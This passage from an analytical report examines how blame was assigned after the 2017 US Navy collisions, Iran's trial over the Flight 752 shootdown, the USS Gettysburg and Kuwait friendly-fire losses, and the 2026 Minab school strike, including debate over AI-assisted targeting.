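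Richardson's own remarks did more damage. In military law, commanders decide whom to try and usually select the jurors, so a commander who reveals what verdict he wants commits unlawful command influence. Richardson had told reporters that the ships' officers were "at fault", and a Navy lawyer testified that he had told an auditorium full of her colleagues, "it was negligent". In December 2018 the judge, Captain Jonathan Stephens, found "apparent" unlawful command influence by Richardson and his deputy, Admiral Bill Moran. Stephens accepted Caldwell's statement that their remarks had not swayed him and let Benson's case continue, but gave the defence more means to find out whether jurors felt pressure.

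A month later Stephens disqualified Caldwell as well. Caldwell was supposed to be neutral, but at other officers' disciplinary hearings he had planned to ask questions that prosecutors had written to gather evidence against Benson, including one that ended, "Did he even care?" Any replacement had to outrank Caldwell, which in practice left Richardson and the secretary of the Navy, Richard Spencer. In April 2019 Richardson dismissed the remaining charges, and Spencer sent Benson and Combs public letters of censure. These letters carry no legal weight, according to KPBS (2019), but they let the Navy declare in public what it had not proved in court. In Benson's letter, Spencer accused him of "ineffective leadership and poor judgement", according to Navy Times' *In the aftermath of the Fitzgerald collision* (2019).

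Butler comes closest to being a moral crumple zone. Prosecutors accused him, among other things, of failing to "gain a proper understanding" of the steering system. He had received at most an hour of instruction on it, and the Navy's manual left out important functions. He had also cleared the sailors from Antietam without training them properly, and told the court that he should have gone through the instructions page by page. He was at fault, but the Navy had also failed to train its sailors properly, and on a larger scale. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or deploying the system.

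The Navy removed senior commanders, but no one above the two ships' captains was criminally charged. Richardson fired Aucoin, and Swift announced his retirement after learning that he would not be promoted. The U.S. 7th Fleet's *CTF 70 and DESRON 15 commanders relieved due to loss of confidence* (2017) announced the removal of Rear Admiral Charles Williams and Captain Jeffrey Bennett, Benson's immediate superior. Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden, the Navy's top surface warfare officer, stepped down about three weeks before he had planned to retire, according to Navy Times' *Surface Navy boss steps down, turns over with his relief* (2018). They were the largest group of senior officers to lose their posts over accidents since the Second World War.

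### The captain's absolute responsibility

By long tradition, a Navy captain answers for everything that happens on the ship, including while the captain is asleep. Richardson told Congress that the two captains "had complete ownership" of the causes of the collisions. There is a good case for the tradition. A captain has more authority over the ship than anyone else aboard. If responsibility could be divided, the watch officer could blame the radar operator, and the radar operator could blame the repair yard. A captain who must answer for everything has a reason to check everything. Captains generally accept this responsibility, and Benson did not contest his dismissal.

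The doctrine also applied to some choices Benson actually made. He decided to sleep while a largely new crew took the ship through heavy traffic at night. The NTSB criticised his planning and his decision not to add a more experienced officer to the bridge, according to gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation*.

Responsibility makes a captain more careful only about things he can change. In ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice*, Michael Junge, a retired captain who wrote a book on the subject, said that captains' accountability now far exceeds their authority. Benson's superiors had cut short his training schedule to send the ship on missions. Richardson assured Congress that he would give a medal to a captain who said his ship could not sail safely. Former captains scoffed at this, and one called refusing to sail "impossible". Shortly before the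 collision, an officer overheard Bennett berating Benson for asking for help with faulty computers. Benson said that if he had refused to go, somebody else would have taken the ship out.

The doctrine of holding captains responsible did not prevent further accidents in 2017. Antietam had run aground some months before Fitzgerald's collision, and its captain went from likely future admiral to outcast. Aucoin fired Benson, Fitzgerald's captain, three days before McCain's collision. People criticised Benson most for deciding not to be on the bridge, but Sanchez, McCain's captain, got up soon after midnight to be on his. Sanchez lacked an accurate account of how his ship's controls worked, which the Navy sent to its destroyers only after ten of his crew had died.

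Harsher punishment may also drive out good officers. One told ProPublica that he would retire before commanding a ship again, and another captain said that "the herd is spooked". These are only a few officers, most of them sympathetic to Benson, and nobody has measured the effect on safety. Safety more plausibly improved through new throttles, better instructions and larger crews, none of which required convicting anyone of homicide. By August 2019 a Navy reform council had carried out more than 100 recommendations, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019).

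Removing a captain is easier to defend than prosecuting one. If a captain's officers failed to wake him, a navy can reasonably decide that it no longer trusts him without proving that he committed a crime. Convicting him of negligent homicide requires proof that he himself was careless, and his rank alone doesn't prove that. Benson's lawyer, Commander Justin Henderson, said the Navy had never tested in court its idea that captains are liable for every risk.

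If answering for everything makes commanders careful, the admirals who set the schedules and buy the equipment should answer for everything too. The Navy has occasionally taken steps toward this. Vice Admiral Richard Brown took over Rowden's post in 2018 and still held it when a fire destroyed USS Bonhomme Richard in San Diego in 2020. The secretary of the Navy censured him for failures of leadership after he had retired, according to 10News' *Navy secretary censures retired admiral for USS Bonhomme Richard fire*.

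## Iran's prosecution of the crew that shot down Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 a missile crew of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force separate from the regular army, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. Three years later an Iranian military court convicted a commander over the deaths, which the US Navy had failed to do after its two collisions. The court also convicted nine other servicemen. Many of the victims' relatives rejected the trial because they thought it protected the senior officials who had put missiles on high alert beside an open airport.

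Five days before the shootdown, an American drone had killed Major General Qassem Soleimani, an IRGC commander. At around 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops used. It expected retaliation, so it moved mobile missile launchers into position around Tehran. Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off at 6:12.

For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the plane, and a military spokesman called such reports "psychological warfare". When they admitted it, the head of the IRGC's aerospace force, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, blamed "the hasty decision of one person". The most detailed outside account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a forensic team with access to classified intelligence. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was hardly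 neutral, but the team accepted more of Iran's story than the Canadian government's rhetoric would suggest.

### Iran's account of the launch

The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile launcher on a tracked vehicle. It measures the direction of a target from its own heading, so its computer has to know where north is. Iran's accident investigators gave this sequence:

| Time | What happened, according to Iran |
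|---|---|
| 4:54 | The crew moved the launcher about 100 metres and did not realign it with north |
| 6:07 | The crew switched it from standby to operation |
| 6:13:56 | The operator detected Flight 752 and classified it as a threat |
| 6:14:19 | He tried to report the target to a coordination centre, which never received the message |
| 6:14:39 | He fired the first missile without permission |
| 6:15:09 | He fired the second |
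| 6:18:23 | The airliner hit the ground |

The alignment error was 105 degrees, though investigators first reported 107. It rotated everything on the screen, so an airliner climbing out of the airport to the southeast seemed to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile.

Hajizadeh said the man had ten seconds to decide. Iran's own timeline shows he had 43 seconds between detection and launch, including 20 after the failed call, and another half minute before the second missile. The Canadian team's experts thought he could probably also have stopped a missile in flight by cutting its radar guidance.

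The Iranian investigators' *Factual Report* of July 2020 described the misalignment as the start of a "hazard chain" that other planned measures could have controlled. One of those measures was the call to the coordination centre. The defence publication Janes pointed out that the centre might have noticed the alignment error if the message had arrived.

### What the operator could see

Like other air defence systems, the Tor-M1 finds and tracks targets automatically, and after launch it steers the missile by radio until a fuse sets off the warhead near the target. A human operator decides what the target is and whether to fire. This crew therefore had more control over the decision than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the Patriot's computer had already labelled the jet a missile. Iran has never explained which data the Tor-M1 operator used.

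His screen would typically have shown an icon for the target, rings marking distance and lines marking his assigned sector. The best technical evidence against him is that Flight 752 was climbing, which an incoming cruise missile would not normally do, and the wrong heading should not have affected the speed or altitude shown. But the Government of Canada's team could not establish how precisely his launcher displayed altitude. Its experts also thought that he might have fixated on his sector, which seemed to face Iraq, and overlooked signs that the target was an airliner. The crew of the Vincennes had also mistaken an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacker.

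Other checks may not have been available. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment often sends queries on a frequency band that civil transponders don't answer. The Tor-M1 can carry a television camera, which might have picked up the plane's flashing lights in the dark, but the glow near the horizon could have hidden them.

The team wrote that a Tor-M1 in good condition should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but also that the system cannot easily do so by itself. Both can be true if the operator is supposed to get help from a headquarters that knows which airliners are flying. Bode and Watts list sufficient understanding of the situation as a condition for meaningful human control, and a crew with a rotated map and no contact with headquarters lacked that understanding. The team had also heard that the operator might have been a Tor-M1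 trainer, which would make it harder to excuse him for the misalignment.

### The decisions above the crew

Iran's military had rated the risk of mistakenly shooting down an airliner "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four air routes in the west, and "low" for departures from Tehran. It cleared the western routes of traffic at about 5:15 but kept Tehran's airport open, although launchers were under the flight path and, in Hajizadeh's words, "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire".

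The only precaution that covered Flight 752 was a rule that the military had to approve each take-off. It approved this one before the pilots started the engines, so someone in the military knew that the plane was coming. Iran has not shown whether anyone told the missile crew. IranWire's *Flight 752 Khamenei Ordered IRGC Missile Systems Deployment Near Tehran Airport*, which draws on documents from the closed trial, reports the defendants' claim that the national air defence network did not know about the two IRGC batteries near the airport. The defendants had an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, the precaution could hardly have worked, because the network did not know there was a crew to warn.

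The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, treats airspace as a conflict zone when forces on heightened alert might endanger civil aircraft. Its guidance makes states responsible for warning airlines early enough to plan around the danger. Iran had issued such warnings for past military exercises, but it issued none for Tehran that night. At 3:40, the US regulator told American airlines to stay out of Iranian airspace, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list.

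Iran defended its decision by citing its experience managing air traffic during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. After the shootdown killed 176 people, its military repeated the risk assessment, this time including the chain of errors. It again concluded that the flight had been safe to depart, so its method is not much use for assessing risk.

Iran's investigators partly blamed the airline, which they thought should have followed events on social media. This was partly self-serving, since the airline could not have known where the launchers were. But in 2024 an Ontario judge also found that the airline had not assessed the risk properly and so could not rely on a treaty limit on damages, as Iran International reported.

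The Government of Canada's team thought that the crew's immediate superiors had missed several chances to catch the misalignment. Nine airliners had left the airport earlier that day, four of them after the launcher's supposed move. Those four should have appeared in the wrong place on the crew's screen, and a headquarters with a correct picture should have noticed. Iran says the launcher was on standby until 6:07. The team found this hard to believe, given that it was a night of maximum alert, and also doubted that moving the launcher 100 metres would have upset the alignment at all.

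IranWire's account gives the standby claim some support, because it also describes the crew shutting the system down about an hour before the shootdown and later getting an urgent request to switch it back on. If so, the superiors had fewer chances to notice the problem. But it would also mean that Flight 752 was the first airliner to take off after the crew switched the system on, and that the crew shot it down within eight minutes.

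### The closed trial

Under ICAO's rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, even if its own forces shot the plane down. The investigators are supposed to be independent and to look for causes rather than assign blame. Iran's investigators were part of its civil aviation authority and declared the military's actions outside their scope, which left the questions about command to a military court.

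In 2021 the court notified families that it had barred the prosecution of several state bodies, the former head of civil aviation, the IRGC's commander-in-chief and Hajizadeh, according to a statement by the victims' families' association in IranWire's *Iran's Judiciary Exonerates Top Officials For Flight 752* (2021). The association complained that all the blame fell on "low-ranking subordinates", although the nine accused men it listed included two brigadier generals. Iran has not published what the generals did wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether the court considered the decision to keep the airport open.

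The trial of ten men opened in November 2021, and the judiciary announced the verdicts on 16 April 2023. It did not name the commander, but IranWire identifies him as Captain Mehdi Khosravi. He received three years for the deaths and ten for ignoring safety protocols, but had to serve only the longer term, according to Aviación al Día's *Iran sentences 10 military personnel for downing Ukraine Airlines plane in 2020* (2023). Some reports therefore gave his sentence as 13 years and others as ten. The other nine men received between one and three years. Two of them had helped run the launcher and got a year each, according to Firstpost's *Iran's judiciary announces jail terms for those behind downing of Ukraine flight*.

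The commander therefore received a sentence more than three times as long for breaking the rules as for the 176 deaths. The judiciary's news agency said he had fired "contrary to orders" and without authorization, according to Agence France-Presse's *Iran court jails 10 troops over 2020 Ukraine jet downing* (2023). Yet it also attributed his action to "ignorance of the situation" and a mistaken belief that the target was hostile, as quoted in RFE/RL's *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison In 2020 Downing* (2023). It is unclear who fired. The accident investigators blamed "the operator", the court blamed the commander, and the list from 2021 names two other men as operators.

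Tayebi reports in *Families Of Flight PS752 Victims Criticize Iran's Judiciary For 'Show Trial'* that the families' association called the proceedings a "show trial" and that more than 70 relatives withdrew their complaints at various stages. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the authorities had never disclosed critical evidence for the claim of human error and had harassed and intimidated victims' relatives.

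Some relatives believe that the IRGC knew it was shooting at an airliner. Mohsen Asadi-Lari, who lost his son and daughter, maintained that the defendants' testimony proved it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Accused of Intentionally Downing Ukrainian Plane*. A Canadian civil court had also ruled the shootdown an intentional act of terrorism. The Canadian forensic team, however, found no evidence of premeditation and thought a mistake more likely. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about scapegoats, because a commander who knowingly destroyed an airliner would deserve a much heavier sentence, even if someone had ordered him to do it.

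### Appeals, release and the cases abroad

Iranian officials and a lawyer for some of the families have disagreed about whether the case is over. In July 2023 the foreign ministry's spokesman called the court's decision final, according to Aviacionline's *Iranian tribunal releases final ruling on Ukraine Boeing 737-800 missile strike case* (2023). In January 2024 the lawyer, Mahmoud Alizadeh Tabatabaei, said that the sentences were still not final, that the main defendant was out on bail after serving more than half his term, and that the other nine had never gone to prison. The next day the judiciary's news agency denied that the main defendant had been released, according to Iran International's *Iran Claims Key Suspect In Ukrainian Airliner Downing Still Detained* (2024). The lawyer's claim about time served is puzzling, since four years in custody is less than half of a ten-year sentence.

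Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom meanwhile sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023, as Bidnenko describes in *Ukraine dispatch* (2023). In January 2024 they also complained to the ICAO Council that Iran had used weapons against a civil aircraft in flight. The Council rejected Iran's preliminary objection on 17 March 2025 and allowed the complaint to proceed, according to Iran International's *PS752 case advances as Iran's legal challenge fails* (2025).

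A month later Iran asked the International Court of Justice to overturn that decision. The Council had decided only that it could hear the case, although the Kyiv Independent's *Iran files UN court case against Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and UK* describes the ruling as holding Tehran responsible. Both proceedings concern Iran's responsibility as a state, so neither can convict or acquit individual officers.

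### Insubordinate operator or scapegoat?

The commander may have broken a rule and still be taking the blame for people who made the mistake likely. Four kinds of evidence would show how much of the fault was his.

| Evidence | Would count against the commander | Would suggest a scapegoat | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orders in force | A ban on firing without approval, even when out of contact | Permission to fire if contact failed | Iran's word that there was a ban |
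| Communications records | Other crews could reach headquarters | Many crews were cut off, with no backup | Iran's word that the message never arrived |
| The launcher's own recordings | A clear display of a climbing target | A display that resembled an attack | Nothing |
| What superiors told the crew | A warning that airliners were flying | False information that none were | IranWire's account of court documents |

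The message would be missing from the centre's records whether the man never called or his call failed. Records from other crews would help show which happened, since an overloaded network should have cut them off too. Iran has not reported that other crews were cut off.

According to IranWire, an IRGC colonel wrongly told the crew's commander that the Americans had hit the communications centre, that the airspace was closed and that the airport had shut down. The colonel then urged him to switch the launcher back on, saying that a cruise missile was approaching. If this is true, the "ignorance of the situation" for which the court faulted the commander came largely from a superior officer. The colonel's name is not among the nine that the families published in 2021.

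IranWire has not published the documents, and its article does not explain how the colonel reached a crew that had lost contact with its command centre. Another important witness, the officer in charge of the IRGC centre that gave Flight 752 its final clearance, did not attend the trial. Iran later reported that he had been killed in Damascus.

The commander probably fired without permission. The Canadian team knew of nothing to contradict this, and thought it very unlikely that anyone had authorized him to launch without approval. But "insubordination" suggests that he knowingly defied an order, while the court's own explanation was that he thought a missile was coming. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, accused Iran's leaders of hiding behind "low-ranking scapegoats". The Canadian team's findings also put some of the fault on the leaders, but they do not clear the crew.

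Iran holds nearly all the missing evidence. A state might keep its air defence recordings secret for ordinary military reasons, so withholding them does not prove a cover-up. The bulldozing of the crash site within hours, before foreign investigators could examine it, is harder to explain innocently.

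## USS Gettysburg and the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2024 to 2026

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18 jets for cruise missiles as they came in to land on an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It shot down one and narrowly missed the other. The two aviators in the first jet survived by ejecting just before the missile struck. The Navy's investigators blamed the ship's captain but also found that the ship's identification equipment was faulty. The Navy has published far more about the shootdown than Iran has about Flight 752, although it has not revealed whom it punished.

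Gettysburg used a much newer version of Aegis than Vincennes had. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the ship was the first cruiser of its class to go through a modernization programme that significantly upgraded its air defences.

### The night of the shootdown

The carrier, USS Harry S. Truman, led a group of warships fighting Yemen's Houthi movement, which had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On the evening of 21 December, the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The group shot down two of the missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, and anyone on watch had good reason to expect another missile.

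Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole group but had taken no part in planning the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the watch in the ship's combat information centre did not understand the timing of the operation or the plan for the jets' return. Commanders also changed the plan during the night, reassigning some of the strike jets to defend the group against drones and missiles. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

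Marine Corps Times gives a timeline in Greenwich time, three hours behind the Red Sea. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. Several other problems overlapped later, as the jets were returning. The cruiser's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, a surveillance plane overhead, was having problems, and the cruiser's IFF was malfunctioning. The watch changed during this period, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). People on Gettysburg also believed that all the friendly jets had already landed.

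The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". In 2003 Patriot's computer had labelled the Tornado a missile, but the Navy has published nothing to suggest that Aegis did the same here. The crew on watch seem to have concluded for themselves that the jets were missiles.

At about 23:25 Gettysburg fired a surface-to-air missile at the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew assumed the missile was meant for a drone until it changed course towards them. The crew of the second jet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile coming. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot lit the afterburners and told the other crew member, "Give it one more second", while holding the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg had also targeted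 a third jet but did not fire at it.

At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer became the first of its staff to notice something wrong, seeing friendly symbols where the group had been tracking a supposed cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have spared the second jet. But the delay left the third jet in danger for longer than necessary.

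### Faulty equipment and a bad decision

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the investigation. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of his 152-page report in December 2025. Much of it describes the poor condition of the systems the ship used to tell friend from enemy. Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks. The IFF sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, failed to display replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted mode that succeeded Mode 4), or failed to match replies with the tracks from the group's shared radar network. The strike group had done very little about these failures. Business Insider, which reviewed the report before its release, adds that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that connects the ship's sensors and weapons with those of other units.

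The crew also had little practice with the group it was defending. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and had entered the Red Sea on 18 December. Before the deployment, the Navy cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. A strike group official complained to the investigators that the units "never really got a chance to learn from the integration".

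The investigators nevertheless called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, but judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also thought he could have understood and mitigated both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of proficiency.

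The investigators also faulted his team for not providing "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is about to make a mistake. They found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators also criticized people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

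The Navy's one-paragraph public summary covered only part of this. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It mentions neither the IFF nor Link 16, so a reader who saw only the summary could have assumed that Aegis had worked properly. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, but soon afterward described malfunctions in the cruiser's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.

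The Navy did acknowledge the faults. On the day of the release, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Another officer said the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and was "across the board". This fleet-wide spending was slightly less than the price of the lost jet, which Business Insider puts at roughly $60 million. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

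The software flaw cannot fully explain the shootdown. More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had fought in the region, presumably many with the same flaw, and Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down an American jet. But probably few of those ships had to guard a carrier while its jets were landing, hours after a missile attack and with a new watch at the screens.

### What a missing reply was worth

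The complaint about relying on technology needs clarifying, because the IFF never indicated that the jets were hostile. The watch gave too much weight to the lack of a friendly reply. How much a missing reply should have counted depended on whether the equipment was working.

Suppose that, before checking the IFF, the watch thought the contact was ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile, and that a missile never sends a friendly reply. The probability that a contact showing no reply is a missile then depends only on the share of friendly jets that show no reply. The ten-to-one odds are illustrative and do not come from the Navy.

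| State of the ship's IFF | Friendly jets that show no reply | Odds of a missile after no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 in 50 | 5 to 1 |
| Failing intermittently | 1 in 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Not working at all | All | 1 to 10 |

The operator sees the same "unknown" track in every row, but the track is probably a missile if the equipment is working and probably a friendly jet if the equipment is failing. Whoever went off watch without mentioning the fault left out what the new operators most needed to know.

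This partly excuses the people who had just sat down at the consoles, but it is a weaker excuse for anyone who had been aboard for the previous weeks. Several watchstanders told the investigators that the IFF failed often, so they had reason to be suspicious of a missing reply even if they didn't know the system was down then. Link 16 had also been out for three hours that evening. The investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly, according to The Washington Times. Asking the carrier whether all its jets were back would have been another obvious check.

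The crew of Vincennes would have done better to trust Aegis more, and the crew of Gettysburg to trust it less. General advice to trust the system or to question it would therefore not have helped either crew much, because they needed to know which of its outputs they could rely on at the time.

### Whether the captain was a crumple zone

Hodges did not write the faulty software, cut the exercise to two days or leave his own ship out of the planning. When his superiors changed the plan during the night, he questioned it. The investigators thought fatigue might have affected the crew. A low-flying cruise missile can hit a ship within a couple of minutes of appearing over the horizon, and 37 sailors had died on Stark after its officers held fire. If the report had blamed the shootdown entirely on his bad judgement, he would have been a good example of a moral crumple zone.

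The investigation spread fault across the watch, the strike group's staff and the admiral in charge. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation as fleet commander, also blamed himself. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk," he wrote, referring to the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. This was an unusually direct admission from an officer three levels above the console operators.

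The investigators also had good grounds for giving Hodges the largest share. He made the decision to fire, and part of their case concerns the preceding weeks, when he had much more time to act than he did that night. He could not repair the software, but he could have insisted that every new watch learn the current state of the IFF, or required a second source before anyone fired at an unidentified track near the carrier. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, read the findings similarly for Task & Purpose. He thought the equipment faults and poor training made a misidentification likely, but the order to fire was still inappropriate and preventable.

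The blame in the report therefore looks shared and mostly fair. If the Navy punished the operators who had just come on watch for trusting an IFF system that nobody had told them was broken, the term "moral crumple zone" would fit them better than it fits Hodges. It is not publicly known whether the Navy did so.

### Punishments without names

Hodges left the ship in January 2025, about a month after the shootdown. It seems more likely that his tour ended normally than that he was dismissed, though he may have received some other penalty. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour. Marine Corps Times and TWZ both write that he was "relieved", but the Navy uses that word for ordinary handovers as well as dismissals. In its release on the Truman investigations, the Navy announced that it had removed the carrier's captain over a collision, citing a loss of confidence.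 It announced no such removal for Hodges.

The Navy redacted the names and punishments from the report. A senior officer told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved" and that top commanders had found them appropriate, but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to know who had been held accountable and whether a shortage of money for maintenance and training had played a part.

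After the 2017 collisions, the Navy announced charges against individual officers, and its leaders spoke publicly about their guilt. This time, the Navy's secrecy protected junior sailors from being publicly scapegoated, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the punishments matched the findings. The officer's assurance covered "operators", so it is unclear whether anyone faced consequences for the software, the shortened exercise or the neglected repairs.

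Some of the Truman's aviators were unhappy much earlier. The pilot of the first jet shared his account with squadron mates, and it ended up on social media. The investigators said it was leaked because the aircrew were upset at an apparent "lack of accountability" and at seeing nothing done to prevent another shootdown.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

A larger loss followed on the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. The American statement did not specify what kind of weapon hit the jets.

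Many people first suspected a Patriot battery, which was understandable because Patriots had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described this suspicion as the general consensus three days after the shootdown and linked the incident to the debate over fully automated weapons. It presented no evidence that AI was involved, and said the cause might have been software, human error or both.

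The Wall Street Journal had already reported a different account from unnamed sources, in which a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles. The physical evidence fits this account quite well. Rogoway (2026) noted in TWZ that one of the jets came down with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. That is less damage than a large ground-launched missile usually does, and the survival of all six crew members also suggests smaller missiles fired from behind. But Rogoway could not confirm the report and did not rule out a ground-based weapon.

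By May, Air Force Times (2026) was reporting as fact that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. A month later, Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, still described that account as uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots had told state television that they bombed an American base in Kuwait and that the raid confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at the F-15s. Their claim adds little support for the account, because they had an obvious interest in taking credit and the account had been public for months.

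The shots therefore more likely came from a fighter. If so, a pilot decided to fire three times, and the closest parallel is the Black Hawk shootdown rather than the Patriot ones. It would still be unclear what the pilot saw, what the IFF showed and what ground controllers said. In June, The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) named the failure to identify the F-15Es as the most important unanswered question. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause. Neither government appears to have published findings or announced discipline.

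### "Incorrect targeting"

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces around the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, Central Command said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*. It was not clear whether anything had hit the jet.

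*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official confirmed American forces had fired on the F16. Central Command had not named the type of aircraft that fired or the weapon, and its statement does not indicate whether automation played any part. The investigation was still open, with no findings about individuals and no announced discipline.

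On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would stop using the term "friendly fire" and call such attacks "Incorrect Targeting". The new term places the error in the choice of target, whereas "friendly fire" describes only who fired on whom. The Pentagon applied the new term to the F-16 before investigators had established whether somebody had chosen badly or been given the wrong information.

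## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the argument over AI or human error

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military apparently had the site on a target list as part of a naval base. The planners had weeks to look at the building, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to classify a moving track within a minute. AI software had helped to select targets for the opening day, and people have argued ever since about whether the software or its users made the mistake.

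### The school and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the IRGC, the force whose missile crew had shot down Flight 752. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school lay inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to a provincial governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) describes families rushing to the school to bring their children to safety.

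Counts of the dead range from 155 to 182. According to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Those categories add up to 155. B.T.'s *Forældre sørger stadig over dræbte børn efter angreb på iransk skole* (2026), a Danish report on a visit to the school by the news agency AFP, gives the same figure as a minimum. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

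Some Iranian figures are higher. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people were killed, and Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, an American television station. Livingstone gives at least 168 deaths in total, so some reports may have confused the total with the number of children. The UN mission's count is probably the most reliable, because it came more than six months after the strike and from investigators who answer to neither government.

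By September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) cites an American official who said the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the site. In late June President Trump said he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible. A month earlier Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

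### How the school stayed on the target list

Armed forces list fixed targets, such as bases, long before attacking them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command's list had grown over decades and that military lawyers scrutinized it. Reviewers recheck the targets in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison at Minab.

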